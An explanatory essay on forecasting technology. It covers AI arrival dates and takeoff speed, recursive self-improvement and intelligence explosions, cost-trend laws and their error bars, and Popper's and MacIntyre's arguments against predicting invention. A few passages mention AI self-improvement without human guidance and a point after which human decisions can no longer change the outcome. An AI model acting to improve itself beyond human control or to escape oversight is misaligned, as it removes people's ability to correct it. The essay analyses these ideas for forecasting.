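# Extrapolating Technological Progress and Forecasting AI Takeoff

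## Capability, arrival date and takeoff

Technological forecasting means predicting what a technology will be able to do, and when. A common method is to measure something about the technology for many years, find a regular pattern and extend it. People now use this method to estimate when artificial intelligence will match or surpass humans at most intellectual work. The mathematician I. J. Good made a different argument in 1965, that machines able to design machines would set off rapid further progress. Ray Kurzweil and others later used curves of computing power to predict dates. Most present forecasts of advanced AI combine a measured trend with some version of Good's argument.

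### What a dated forecast asserts

The claim "superintelligence by 2028" combines a capability with a date. Superintelligence loosely means being much better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and checking for it requires a measure and a threshold above which the word applies. The claim should also include a probability. Without one, a reader can't tell whether the speaker means "almost certainly" or "there is a real chance".

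In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development by much. This is roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, would arrive before 2028.

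Neither milestone is named superintelligence, but other writers use the word for them. The economics blogger Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, applies it to the expert-dominating system. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also applies it to the automated researcher. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the same forecasting group as the November update, uses a stricter definition than either. It requires a superintelligence to exceed the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional. The word therefore refers to three different thresholds, which by the forecasters' estimates AI would cross at different times.

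The choice of threshold can move a forecast date by decades. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, describe a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, and of labour being fully automated by 2116. Some of that 69-year gap makes sense, since full automation requires employers to install the machines as well as engineers to build them. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the wording of the question, which suggests that respondents may not have held either date firmly.

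Quoting a single year without its probability can also mislead readers, because it leaves out most of the forecast. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving within a few years. They later added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were somewhat later. The most likely year falls before the median when a forecast has a long tail of late possibilities. Eli Lifland's December 2025 forecast for automated coding has such a tail, with a 10% chance by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance only by 2085.

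### From a measurement to a date

A **metric** is a quantity that stands in for progress and can be measured repeatedly, such as the cost of solar panels per watt or a score on a test of AI systems. A **trend** is a regular pattern in a metric's past values. **Extrapolation** extends that pattern beyond the last observation.

In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced a metric called the time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. Sarma and colleagues report that the time horizon of the best systems doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and that METR put Claude Opus 4.5, a model Anthropic released in late 2025, at nearly five hours. If that trend continues, three more doublings will take 21 months and bring the time horizon to nearly forty hours, a working week, in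 the second half of 2027.

An **arrival date** is the time when AI first reaches a stated level of capability, and forecasts of arrival dates are often called "timelines". Extrapolating a metric's trend gives only a date when the metric would reach a given value. To turn that into an arrival date for, say, AI that could replace a company's entire coding staff, forecasters have to decide how long a time horizon such an AI would need. The AI Futures Project calls its own estimate of this threshold a guess. An error in the threshold shifts the forecast arrival date even if the trend holds perfectly.

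### Takeoff, and why early does not mean fast

**Takeoff** is the transition from one specified level of AI capability to a much higher one, and takeoff speed refers to how long that transition takes. Defining a takeoff therefore requires two capability thresholds, while defining an arrival date requires only one. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) treats the time until a superhuman researcher exists as part of timelines, and the time from then until superintelligence as takeoff.

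Other writers measure takeoff between different points. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence, and called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, notes that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous. Two people who both expect a "fast takeoff" may have different intervals in mind.

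Arrival date and takeoff speed are separate quantities, and any combination is possible. In each cell of the table, the first year is when a superhuman AI researcher arrives and the second is when superintelligence arrives. The years are invented for illustration.

| | Slow takeoff | Fast takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Early arrival** | 2028, then 2045. AI soon automates AI research, but experiments, chips or data from the outside world hold back what follows. | 2028, then 2029. Present methods suffice, and automated research quickly produces much better methods. |
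| **Late arrival** | 2060, then 2085. Each stage needs ideas that are hard to find. | 2060, then 2061. One missing idea takes decades to find, and by then vast computing power stands ready to exploit it. |

Early or late arrival could each come with a slow or fast takeoff, but these combinations aren't necessarily equally likely, and there are arguments for correlation in both directions. OpenAI's 2023 statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* called early arrival with slow takeoff the safest combination. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, there means AI generally smarter than humans.) It argued partly that an early start makes a slow takeoff more likely, because there are fewer idle chips for a new system to use. But if AGI is easy enough to build soon, far stronger AI probably isn't much harder to build, so early arrival would go with a fast takeoff.

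People who expect a slow takeoff can also expect strong AI to arrive earlier than people who expect a fast one do. Suppose weaker AI becomes useful for research long before it matches human researchers. The passage from weak to strong AI is then long, so the takeoff is slow by one common definition. But because AI starts helping with research early, strong AI arrives sooner than it would have if AI had been useless for research until the last step.

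### Capability and economic impact

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff by economic growth instead of by what AI can do. He called a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Even a slow takeoff would therefore require growth of about 19% a year for four years, several times anything the modern world economy has sustained. A faster takeoff would be even more unusual. In historical estimates that AI Impacts examined, the only times world output doubled over some period without first doubling over a period four times as long were in prehistory or near its end, before 3000 BC.

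**Capability takeoff** and **impact takeoff** can run at different speeds. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy with an AI-driven part and a part that runs on everything else. As an illustration, assume the AI part starts at a thousandth of the size of the rest and doubles every year, while the rest stands still. After five years it is about 3% of the size of the rest, and an economist watching total output has seen very little change. After ten years it is as large as the rest. The effect on total output comes late and abruptly, even though the technology improves at a steady rate.

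Conversely, AI might improve enormously inside a few companies before anyone outside uses it. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment in widely used products, and both from measurable effects on society. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across whole sectors. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but signing up for a chatbot is a much smaller change than rebuilding a factory around electric motors. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

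People also worry about endpoints that neither clock measures. Mowshowitz lists several, including the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome, which could come before output changes at all.

### Continuous progress can be fast

Progress is continuous if it has no sudden jumps, so that every level of capability comes after one only slightly lower. Continuous progress can be slow or fast. A quantity that doubles every two years and one that doubles every two weeks both follow smooth curves, but the second grows about 67-million-fold in a year.

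Christiano's "slow takeoff" forecast is continuous but eventually becomes very fast, as AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, points out. OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly says the transition might start slowly but would probably go quickly in its final stages. A continuous takeoff still has some value for the people living through it, because weaker systems give warning of stronger ones, but the warning is useful only if it leaves time to act.

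### What drives AI progress

AI developers use several inputs to build better systems. **Training compute** is the amount of calculation used to produce a model, measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For the leading models, it has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010, according to Sarma and colleagues. **Experiment compute** is the calculation researchers use to test ideas, most of which never reach a finished model. **Algorithms** are the methods for training and running models, and better ones get the same result with less calculation. **Data** are the text, images and worked tasks a model learns from. Sarma and colleagues cite estimates that developers could exhaust the supply of high-quality public human writing between 2026 and 2032, and it is unclear how far machine-made data can replace it. **Research labour** is the work of writing code,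 choosing experiments and interpreting them. People used to do all of this work, but AI now does a growing share.

Forecasters often fold algorithms and training compute into one number, **effective compute**:

effective compute = software efficiency × training compute

Software efficiency here means how much a given amount of compute achieves, compared with a base year. If a developer uses four times as much training compute as before, and better algorithms get three times as much out of each unit of compute, effective compute rises twelvefold. The model performs about as well as one trained with the old algorithms on twelve times the original compute. Forecasters can therefore place past and future systems on a single scale.

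The formula is convenient, but it treats a gain in efficiency as equally useful for all tasks and model sizes. A new method may help greatly with mathematics and hardly at all with other work, or help only in very large models. Effective compute is also an input, so it cannot be used to forecast an arrival date until someone has linked it to a measure of what AI can do.

Experiment compute does not appear in the formula, but it matters a great deal for software efficiency because researchers usually have to test an idea to know whether it works. If a company gives its researchers better AI assistants and far more computing power in the same year, it is hard to tell which of the two sped up progress. Tadepalli raises this doubt about Anthropic's recent acceleration.

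### Self-improvement and explosion

Once AI supplies research labour, better AI does more research, the research yields more efficient software, and the software makes better AI. **Recursive self-improvement** is a process in which AI improves AI and each gain raises the capacity for further gains. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this loop can run through a whole research organisation of AI agents, people, automated tests and computers. It does not require a program that rewrites its own code.

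Definitions of recursive self-improvement differ on how much of the work humans may do. *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI* (Scribner, 2026), published by the news site Axios, defines it as a model building better versions of itself without human guidance. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Ord (2026), includes cases where humans still do almost all the work. The process has already begun by Ord's definition, but it had not begun by Scribner's when the Axios article appeared in September 2026. Ord's broader definition is more useful for forecasting because it leaves the size of the effect open, including loops that only multiply the speed of progress and loops whose gains soon fade.

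An **intelligence explosion** is the strong case, where recursive self-improvement keeps progress accelerating until it hits some limit. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) instead describes the outcome as exponential growth in capability. That description seems too weak, because exponential growth means a constant doubling time, and training compute has grown in roughly that way for over a decade without an explosion. In an explosion, each doubling takes less time than the last, for example twelve months, then nine, then seven.

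A loop in which AI improves AI can start without leading to sustained acceleration, because successive improvements may become harder to find faster than AI becomes better at finding them. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that gains over a few generations of systems do not necessarily imply that acceleration will last. Feedback too weak to sustain itself can still bring arrival dates forward, as it did for both AGI and superintelligence in the simulations of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), compared with a run that had no feedback.

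### Two questions

The first question is whether technological progress, including progress in AI capability, follows trends that people can extrapolate. The second is whether the claim that AI will improve itself implies any date for very capable systems. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. Someone may trust the trend in time horizons for the next few years but think self-improvement will add little, because experiments would still take time to run. Someone else may find Good's argument convincing but decline to predict even the decade when such systems will arrive, because the argument's premises don't include a rate of progress or a starting point.

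Reactions to the November 2026 forecast show that people can draw very different conclusions from the same evidence. Lifland and colleagues relied mainly on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Mowshowitz expects that a superhuman AI researcher would quickly lead to AI that dominates experts in every field, because the researcher could build it. Tadepalli replies that METR's evidence concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on that further step. People who expect a long wait for superintelligence usually doubt that step because they think progress in other fields needs data that AI research cannot supply. Faster progress inside an AI company should therefore lead them to expect automated AI research sooner, but it gives them no reason to expect a shorter takeoff.

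## How well cost trends in technology have predicted the future

Production costs are the easiest place to test whether people can extrapolate technological progress, because companies and governments have recorded them for decades. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) begins with three sources of electricity. Adjusted for inflation, coal cost about as much when the paper was written as it had in 1890. The cost of nuclear electricity in the United States had doubled or tripled. The price of solar panels had fallen roughly 2,330-fold, from about $1,910 per watt of capacity in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013. A forecaster has to decide whether patterns like these will last, and how wrong the forecast might be, without the hindsight that makes them look obvious.

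### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, who later ran the chipmaker Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals. Researchers now use **Moore's law** more broadly, for the claim that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year:

cost after t years = cost today × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost. It is negative when a technology is getting cheaper, and a μ of −0.10 means the cost falls by about 9.5% a year.

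In his 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, Theodore Wright related cost to experience instead of time. Under **Wright's law**, the cost of a unit falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by making things.

If costs depend only on time, as in Moore's law, nobody can make them fall faster. But if Wright's law holds because production causes costs to fall, a government can make solar power cheaper sooner by paying people to install more of it. Causation could also run the other way, since people buy more of a product when its price falls.

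Wright's law and Moore's law are hard to tell apart because cumulative production usually grows exponentially. When production doubles at regular intervals, a fixed percentage saving per doubling is also a fixed percentage saving per year. In the solar module data from *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017), cumulative production doubled about every 2.2 years, and the price fell about 23% with each doubling. That implies a fall of about 11% a year, which matches the trend in prices plotted against time alone.

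Researchers can distinguish the laws only if production surges or collapses, and even then cumulative production hides much of the change because it is a running total that one bad year barely changes. For magnesium, the standard deviation of yearly growth in log terms was 0.63 for production but only 0.21 for cumulative production. *Forecasting technological progress* (Lafond, 2025) reviews a decade of this research and cites a study that treats World War II as a natural experiment, since armies ordered aircraft and ships for reasons that had little to do with falling prices.

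### Which law forecasts better

**Hindcasting** means making a forecast from a past date, using only the data available then, and comparing it with what happened. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) tested six proposed laws by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. A law that based cost only on each year's production did worse on short-range forecasts, which suggests that accumulated experience matters as well as the scale of current production.

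Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting laws, and products such as beer and aluminium were among the easiest to predict. More complicated laws did not forecast better. One that combined Moore's and Wright's laws fitted past costs well but forecast so badly that Nagy and colleagues left it out of the final comparison. With only ten or twenty years of data, a formula with an extra adjustable number can easily fit chance fluctuations that won't recur.

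In hindcasts for 51 technologies, Lafond and colleagues then gave Wright's law the production figures that later came true, which a real forecaster would not have. It still beat Moore's law only slightly, and when one law was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction. Someone forecasting the likely cost in a given year, assuming business continues as usual, can therefore use time alone without also forecasting production.

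Forecasters who use Wright's law must also decide whose production to count. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines this problem for electrolysers, machines that split water to make hydrogen. A manufacturer in one country may or may not learn from plants of a different design built in another. Different defensible assumptions about how much manufacturers learn from each other led to materially different cost projections, even with the same percentage saving per doubling of cumulative production.

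### Trend lines and random walks

To say how far wrong a forecast might be, Farmer and Lafond had to decide how chance enters Moore's law. Let y(t) be the natural logarithm of cost in year t, so that a constant percentage decline becomes a straight line. The traditional approach treats that line as fixed:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + noise

They preferred a **random walk with drift**:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + noise

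The drift, μ, is the average yearly change, and the noise is a random shock with an average of zero. In a random walk, each year starts from where the last one ended, so a shock carries over into later years, whereas on a fixed trend line it affects only one year's cost.

Suppose a product costs $100 and usually gets 10% cheaper each year, but a shortage of materials pushes next year's price up to $108. A forecaster who expects the price to return to its fixed trend line predicts about $81 for the year after. One who uses the random walk takes 10% off the new price and predicts about $97.

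When Nagy and colleagues forecast the cost of solar power, expensive materials had recently pushed it up. Because they used a fixed trend line, their forecast began with a sharp drop in a single year. Industry experts expected the increase to be short-lived, so a return to the line was a reasonable guess. Across many technologies, though, Farmer and Lafond found that a random walk gave more accurate forecasts on average than a fixed line, especially at short range.

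The choice of model affects the error bars even more. If costs follow a fixed line with a known slope, a forecast for twenty years ahead is as reliable as one for next year. In a random walk, shocks accumulate, so uncertainty grows the further ahead one forecasts, even if the drift is known exactly.

### How the error grows

For a random walk whose yearly shocks are independent, the variance of the forecast error in log cost is:

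K²(τ + τ²/m)

K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ is the number of years ahead being forecast, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the drift.

The τ inside the brackets comes from future shocks. Each year's shock adds K² to the variance, so twenty years add 20K². More past data can't reduce this part.

The τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift. The estimate is an average of m noisy yearly changes, so its variance is K²/m. The same error is added in every year of the forecast, so after τ years the total is τ times as large and its variance is τ² times as large. The two parts of the forecast variance are equal when τ = m, and the part from the drift is larger when the forecast covers more years than the record.

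Solar modules make a good worked example. Farmer and Lafond had 33 yearly changes in price, with μ = −0.10 and K = 0.15. For a forecast 20 years ahead:

- The expected change in log price is 20 × −0.10 = −2. Since e^(−2) is about 0.14, the median forecast is 14% of today's price.
- The variance is 0.15² × (20 + 400/33), or about 0.72, so the standard deviation is about 0.85.
- A 95% band extends about two standard deviations each way, which is a factor of between five and six in price.

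If a module costs $1 today, the median forecast is 14 cents and the band runs from less than 3 cents to a little over 70 cents. Almost all of the band lies well below today's price, so under the formula a fall in price is very likely, but its size is uncertain. With only five yearly changes of data and the same K, the band would widen to a factor of about 19 above and below the median.

### Testing the formula on past costs

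Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. For each technology, they estimated drift and volatility from a window of five yearly changes in cost, then forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. They repeated this, moving the window forward a year each time, which produced 6,391 hindcasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so they could compare errors across technologies as different as milk and transistors.

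The errors grew with forecasting distance roughly as the formula implies, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. This is probably because the formula is based on independent shocks, whereas in the data a year of unusually fast progress tended to be followed by another. Farmer and Lafond therefore added a number, θ, that carries part of each year's shock into the next. With θ = 0.63, the predicted errors closely matched the actual ones at almost every distance.

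They chose 0.63 to produce that match, so it is weaker evidence than it seems, but it is still some evidence because a single value worked across 20 forecast distances. When they estimated θ from the individual cost records, however, the average was only about 0.25, and their tests rejected that value. They accept that using one θ for every technology is probably wrong.

With θ = 0.63, the correction widens the 20-year band in the solar example to a factor of about ten each way and raises its upper end to about 130% of today's price. Farmer and Lafond used the corrected formula for their published forecast, which gave solar modules about a 5% chance of being no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. The simpler formula would have given about 1%.

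There is also less evidence than the number of hindcasts suggests, because many of them overlap. A forecast from 1970 and one from 1971, for example, share most of their data. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough for even one 20-year hindcast, and the 79-year record for American milk supplies about a fifth of the total. To account for the overlap, Farmer and Lafond simulated thousands of artificial datasets with the same structure and checked whether the real errors were unusual by comparison. They also found that giving each technology equal weight didn't change the overall result. For forecasts more than 11 years ahead, where there is less data, there were signs that progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast.

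The test mainly showed that the error bars were the right size. A range from a tenth of the predicted cost to ten times that cost can contain the actual cost nearly every time and still be too wide to help a buyer plan much.

### Technologies that did not improve

The 13 technologies that Farmer and Lafond dropped include crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar, gas pipelines and nuclear electricity. Leaving these out made sense for a study of technologies that improve. But Farmer and Lafond judged improvement over each technology's full record, which includes years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. After five years of falling costs for a new energy source, a forecaster doesn't know whether its long-run costs will resemble those of solar or nuclear.

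This weakens the claim that technologies improve predictably more than it weakens the error formula, because a random walk with a drift near zero might have described the price of corn well. Farmer and Lafond checked that their results held when they removed half the technologies at random, but they started from the 53 they had already kept.

Selection also affected which records entered the database. It holds whatever records researchers could find, and many of the chemicals come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. Lafond and colleagues point out that the compilers took the records from published experience curves, so the products aren't a representative sample. People are more likely to draw such a curve for a product that got cheaper. Nagy and colleagues, Farmer and Lafond, and Lafond and colleagues all used versions of this database, and Farmer worked on all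 three studies. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among three separate teams with separate data.

### Fast improvers are harder to predict

Among the 53 technologies, those that improved faster also had larger shocks. A linear fit to the rate of improvement explains 87% of the variation in volatility (K). Milk got about 2% cheaper a year, with a K of 0.02. Transistors had a μ of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. DNA sequencing improved fastest and was the most volatile, with a μ of −0.84 and a K of 0.83. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this pattern. They suggest that investors in technology may face a trade-off between risk and return, or that rapid improvement amplifies fluctuations.

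A forecaster can't use error bars from slowly improving technologies for a fast-improving one. For DNA sequencing, which had 12 yearly changes on record, the median forecast five years ahead is a 67-fold fall in cost. Even the simpler formula, which understates errors, gives a 95% band extending a factor of about 75 in each direction, from roughly no fall to a fall of about 5,000-fold.

### Structural breaks and imperfect units

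A **structural break** is a lasting change in the process behind a trend, after which the old slope no longer holds. For example, the cost of building coal plants fell until about 1980, then began to rise. A sceptic could say that extrapolation works only until a break happens, and that nobody knows when one will.

Farmer and Lafond reply that their data contain several clear breaks. They did not model these breaks, but the breaks increased the hindcast errors and so widened the error bars, which they calibrated on those errors. They think breaks are not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. This is a good answer for breaks of the kind and frequency found in the sample, but the error bars can't account for a kind of break that none of the 53 technologies went through.

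They give a similar reply about units. Televisions, unlike kilowatt-hours of electricity, have changed over the decades, and prices per television don't reflect improvements in picture quality. They argue that bad units add noise, so cleaner data would probably make the forecasts better. That seems right for random measurement errors, but steady improvement in quality makes the measured trend systematically slower than real progress. The forecast price of a television may then be accurate while the forecast of how good televisions will be is far too low.

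### Trend models against expert forecasts

The main alternative to extrapolation is to ask specialists for their estimates and ranges, a method called expert elicitation. Experts can consider a promising laboratory result before it affects any price. But they can also make the same mistakes as one another or have a stake in the answer. Farmer and Lafond note that for several decades, experts underestimated nuclear costs in the United States by about a factor of three.

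*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared experts' forecasts with models' forecasts for six energy technologies. The models used either time or deployment to forecast costs from various past years, and the forecasts were checked against costs in 2019. The models' ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' medians were generally closer to it. In the paper's forecasts for 2030, the experts' ranges were also generally narrower than the models', so experts seem to have been overconfident as well as less accurate.

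The comparison is small. No forecast reached more than ten years ahead, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, the Italian climate research centre where one of the researchers worked. The six technologies also belong to one sector and tend to move together, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests. The researchers warned against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

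Both approaches also gave median forecasts for 2019 that were higher than the actual costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. This weakens Farmer and Lafond's reply about breaks, because their error bars treat each technology separately, but a change in policy can push many technologies off their old trends at once and in the same direction. Adjusting forecasts towards faster progress isn't a simple correction, since Farmer and Lafond's own long-range hindcasts had slightly overestimated progress.

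Wind power costs also fell much faster after 2015 than experts had predicted that year. In a 2020 survey, described in *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs*, experts expected costs in 2050 to be about half of what the 2015 group had predicted. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) notes that many cost projections for solar power and batteries were still too pessimistic.

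A new technology may have no price record to extrapolate, which makes it hard to forecast its costs without relying on experts. One solution is to ask them an easier question than how fast costs will fall. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which engineers rate how complex a design is and how much each installation has to be customised. Analysts then look up how quickly costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. When tested on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrating solar plants, which use mirrors to collect heat, the method produced ranges that overlapped 83–100% with actual costs.

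### From cheaper goods to new abilities

All these tests concern the cost of things people can already make. They don't cover many other questions about technology, such as how widely people will use it and what new things it will be able to do.

How widely a technology will be used seems harder to extrapolate than its cost. As a rough exercise, Farmer and Lafond extrapolated the growth of solar energy and found that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They gave no error bars and warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from its exponential trend. Solar is still far short of 20%. Lafond has since cited work in progress on whether technologies spread in predictable ways. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026), a doctoral thesis that Lafond and Farmer helped supervise, identifies biases in the standard way of fitting curves to that spread.

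Cost data are even less direct evidence of when new abilities will appear. Falling transistor prices, for example, don't show when a computer program will first be able to hold a conversation. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (2026) addresses this problem more directly by forecasting the chance that a capability of commercial products will advance in a given year. It compares a model that uses four measures of the best products' past advances with one that adds twenty indicators describing the products on the market. The extra indicators made the forecasts worse in most of the 19 test years, from 2005 to 2023. When the larger model gave an advance a high probability, advances happened less often than it predicted.

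Nagy and colleagues had found much the same with costs, where the more complicated laws fitted past data but predicted later costs poorly. A technology's own record may therefore predict both its abilities and its price better than a more detailed description of its market would. But these forecasts only cover capabilities that products already have and that someone has already measured.

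## Whether the growth of knowledge can be predicted at all

Some philosophers think nobody can forecast invention, even in principle. If they are right, the cost forecasts that came true were either lucky or predicted something other than invention. The best-known argument for this view is Karl Popper's, which he summarised in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*.

### Popper's argument

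Popper was attacking historicism, the belief that history follows laws that let people predict its course. One of his main targets was Karl Marx's prediction that capitalism would inevitably give way to socialism. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, goes through Popper's reasoning step by step:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history.
2. Nobody can use rational or scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
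3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can do what theoretical physics does.
5. Therefore historicists are attempting something impossible.

McDonough illustrates the argument with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because he expected population to outgrow the food supply. Malthus couldn't know what later generations would learn about growing food.

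Popper supported step 2 by arguing that "we cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". He found this argument convincing but accepted that it wasn't a proof. He also claimed to have a formal proof that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he concluded that a society can't predict its own future knowledge either.

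Popper's sentence about tomorrow is true almost by definition, since a discovery that someone could work out today wouldn't be tomorrow's discovery. But it is only about the content of discoveries, and step 3 also needs the premise that nobody can predict a discovery's effects without knowing its content. That premise seems false. In 2013 nobody knew every improvement that solar manufacturers would make by 2030, but Farmer and Lafond could still forecast that panels would probably get cheaper. Malthus would also have done better if he had assumed that farmers would keep finding ways to grow more food, even without knowing how.

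Popper himself didn't think he had refuted every social prediction. He allowed that economists can predict what will happen under specified conditions.

### Trends depend on conditions

Popper's distinction between laws and trends is a bigger problem for extrapolation. He thought scientific predictions usually take the conditional form "if one thing happens, another will follow." Astronomers can predict the date of an eclipse unconditionally because they know both the laws of motion and the present state of the solar system. Popper thought unconditional predictions were possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, and human society is none of these.

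A trend describes only what happened while certain conditions held. Popper gave technical progress as an example of a trend that people mistake for a law. He accepted that such trends exist but thought they could change or disappear when their conditions changed (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Karl Popper*). Computer chips are an example. The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) notes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that the long exponential rise in single-processor speed broke down in 2004, while the number of transistors per square centimetre kept growing on schedule.

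Forecasters can respond by stating the conditions their forecasts depend on, as Lifland and colleagues did in their forecast for 2027. They can also estimate how likely those conditions are to last, for example from how often similar trends have broken. Popper's distinction is therefore a strong objection to giving a date as a certainty, but a much weaker one to giving odds.

A forecast can also change the conditions it depends on. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx, learn capitalism's weaknesses and change their practices to prevent a revolution. A forecast might also help bring about what it predicts. Yudkowsky suggests, though he didn't know how to check it, that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to keep up with what the industry expected from Moore's law, which would make progress look smoother than the underlying engineering was.

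### Predicting the wheel

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre made a related argument in *After Virtue* (1981), with an example he credited to Popper. A speaker in the Old Stone Age predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a friend asks what a wheel is, the speaker describes a rim, spokes and an axle, then realises that describing the wheel amounts to inventing it, so nobody else can now do so.

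MacIntyre argues that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that saying for the first time what a radically new thing is amounts to inventing it. *After Virtue, 3rd edition*, Dallas Baptist University's outline of his book, lists conceptual innovation as one of four sources of unpredictability, alongside people's undecided choices, their strategic behaviour towards one another, and chance.

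MacIntyre's argument applies only to radically new concepts. He accepted that Jules Verne could foretell flying machines, because people already had the concepts of flight and of machines. Most AI forecasts are similar. People know what programmers and researchers do, so they can describe a machine that does the same work.

MacIntyre's example of the wheel is unusual because describing a wheel is most of the work of inventing it. Someone can describe a machine that does a researcher's job and still be far from building one. His argument therefore rules out predicting any radically new ideas needed to build such an AI, but not predicting what AI will be able to do.

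MacIntyre also argued from mathematical logic. He imagined a computer program that predicts which unproved statements in a branch of mathematics people will prove within ten years. He thought this would require a procedure for telling provable statements from unprovable ones, and the logician Alonzo Church had shown that no such procedure exists for any system rich enough to express arithmetic. But Church's theorem only rules out a procedure that is right about every statement. It doesn't rule out a mathematician correctly guessing the outcome of eight open problems out of ten, which would predict a good deal about the future of mathematics.

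### Predicting a rate without its content

MacIntyre thought human affairs were partly predictable. One of his examples of a statistical regularity was that assigning more qualified scientists to a well-defined problem makes an early solution more likely. Someone can know this without knowing what the solution will be.

Life insurers rely on the same kind of knowledge. Suppose an insurer has 100,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of dying this year. Even without knowing who will die, it should expect about 1,000 deaths, and if the deaths are independent, there is a 95% chance that the number will be between about 940 and 1,060.

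Technological progress can be predictable if it consists of many small improvements. If a technology receives an average of 400 independent improvements a year, the yearly number will typically vary by chance by about 5%. But if progress depends on an average of four breakthroughs a decade, the number per decade will typically vary by about half.

This reply to Popper and MacIntyre is much less useful when the forecast concerns one specific invention. Suppose that advanced AI needs one missing idea, that someone is equally likely to find it in any year, and that the average wait is 20 years. A forecaster who knew all this would still have to give a very wide range, with a 5% chance of finding the idea within about a year, an even chance within 14 years, and a 5% chance of still waiting after 60.

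Real forecasters don't know the average wait. An insurer can estimate death rates from records of many past deaths, but there are no past inventions of superhuman AI to estimate from. The insurer's calculation also assumes that customers die independently, which isn't true in an epidemic. Improvements in AI also share causes, such as the supply of chips, so one shortage could delay many of them at once.

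### Choosing comparable cases

A forecaster who estimates the odds from past cases has to decide which cases count. Philosophers call this the **reference-class problem**, and the logician John Venn discussed it in 1866. Suppose an insurer wants to estimate the chance that a 60-year-old woman who smokes and runs marathons will die this year. Sixty-year-olds, smokers and marathon runners die at different rates. If the insurer considered only people exactly like her, she would be the only person in the group.

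Insurers can partly solve this problem because they have enough data to estimate the effects of age and smoking separately. AI forecasters have far fewer cases and disagree about which are relevant. Kurzweil compared the arrival of superhuman AI with the past course of Moore's law. The economist Robin Hanson compared it with earlier transitions to faster economic growth, such as the beginnings of farming and industry. Yudkowsky also cites an online commenter who grouped belief in superhuman AI with other beliefs in the coming of a new world and said such beliefs had a 0% success rate.

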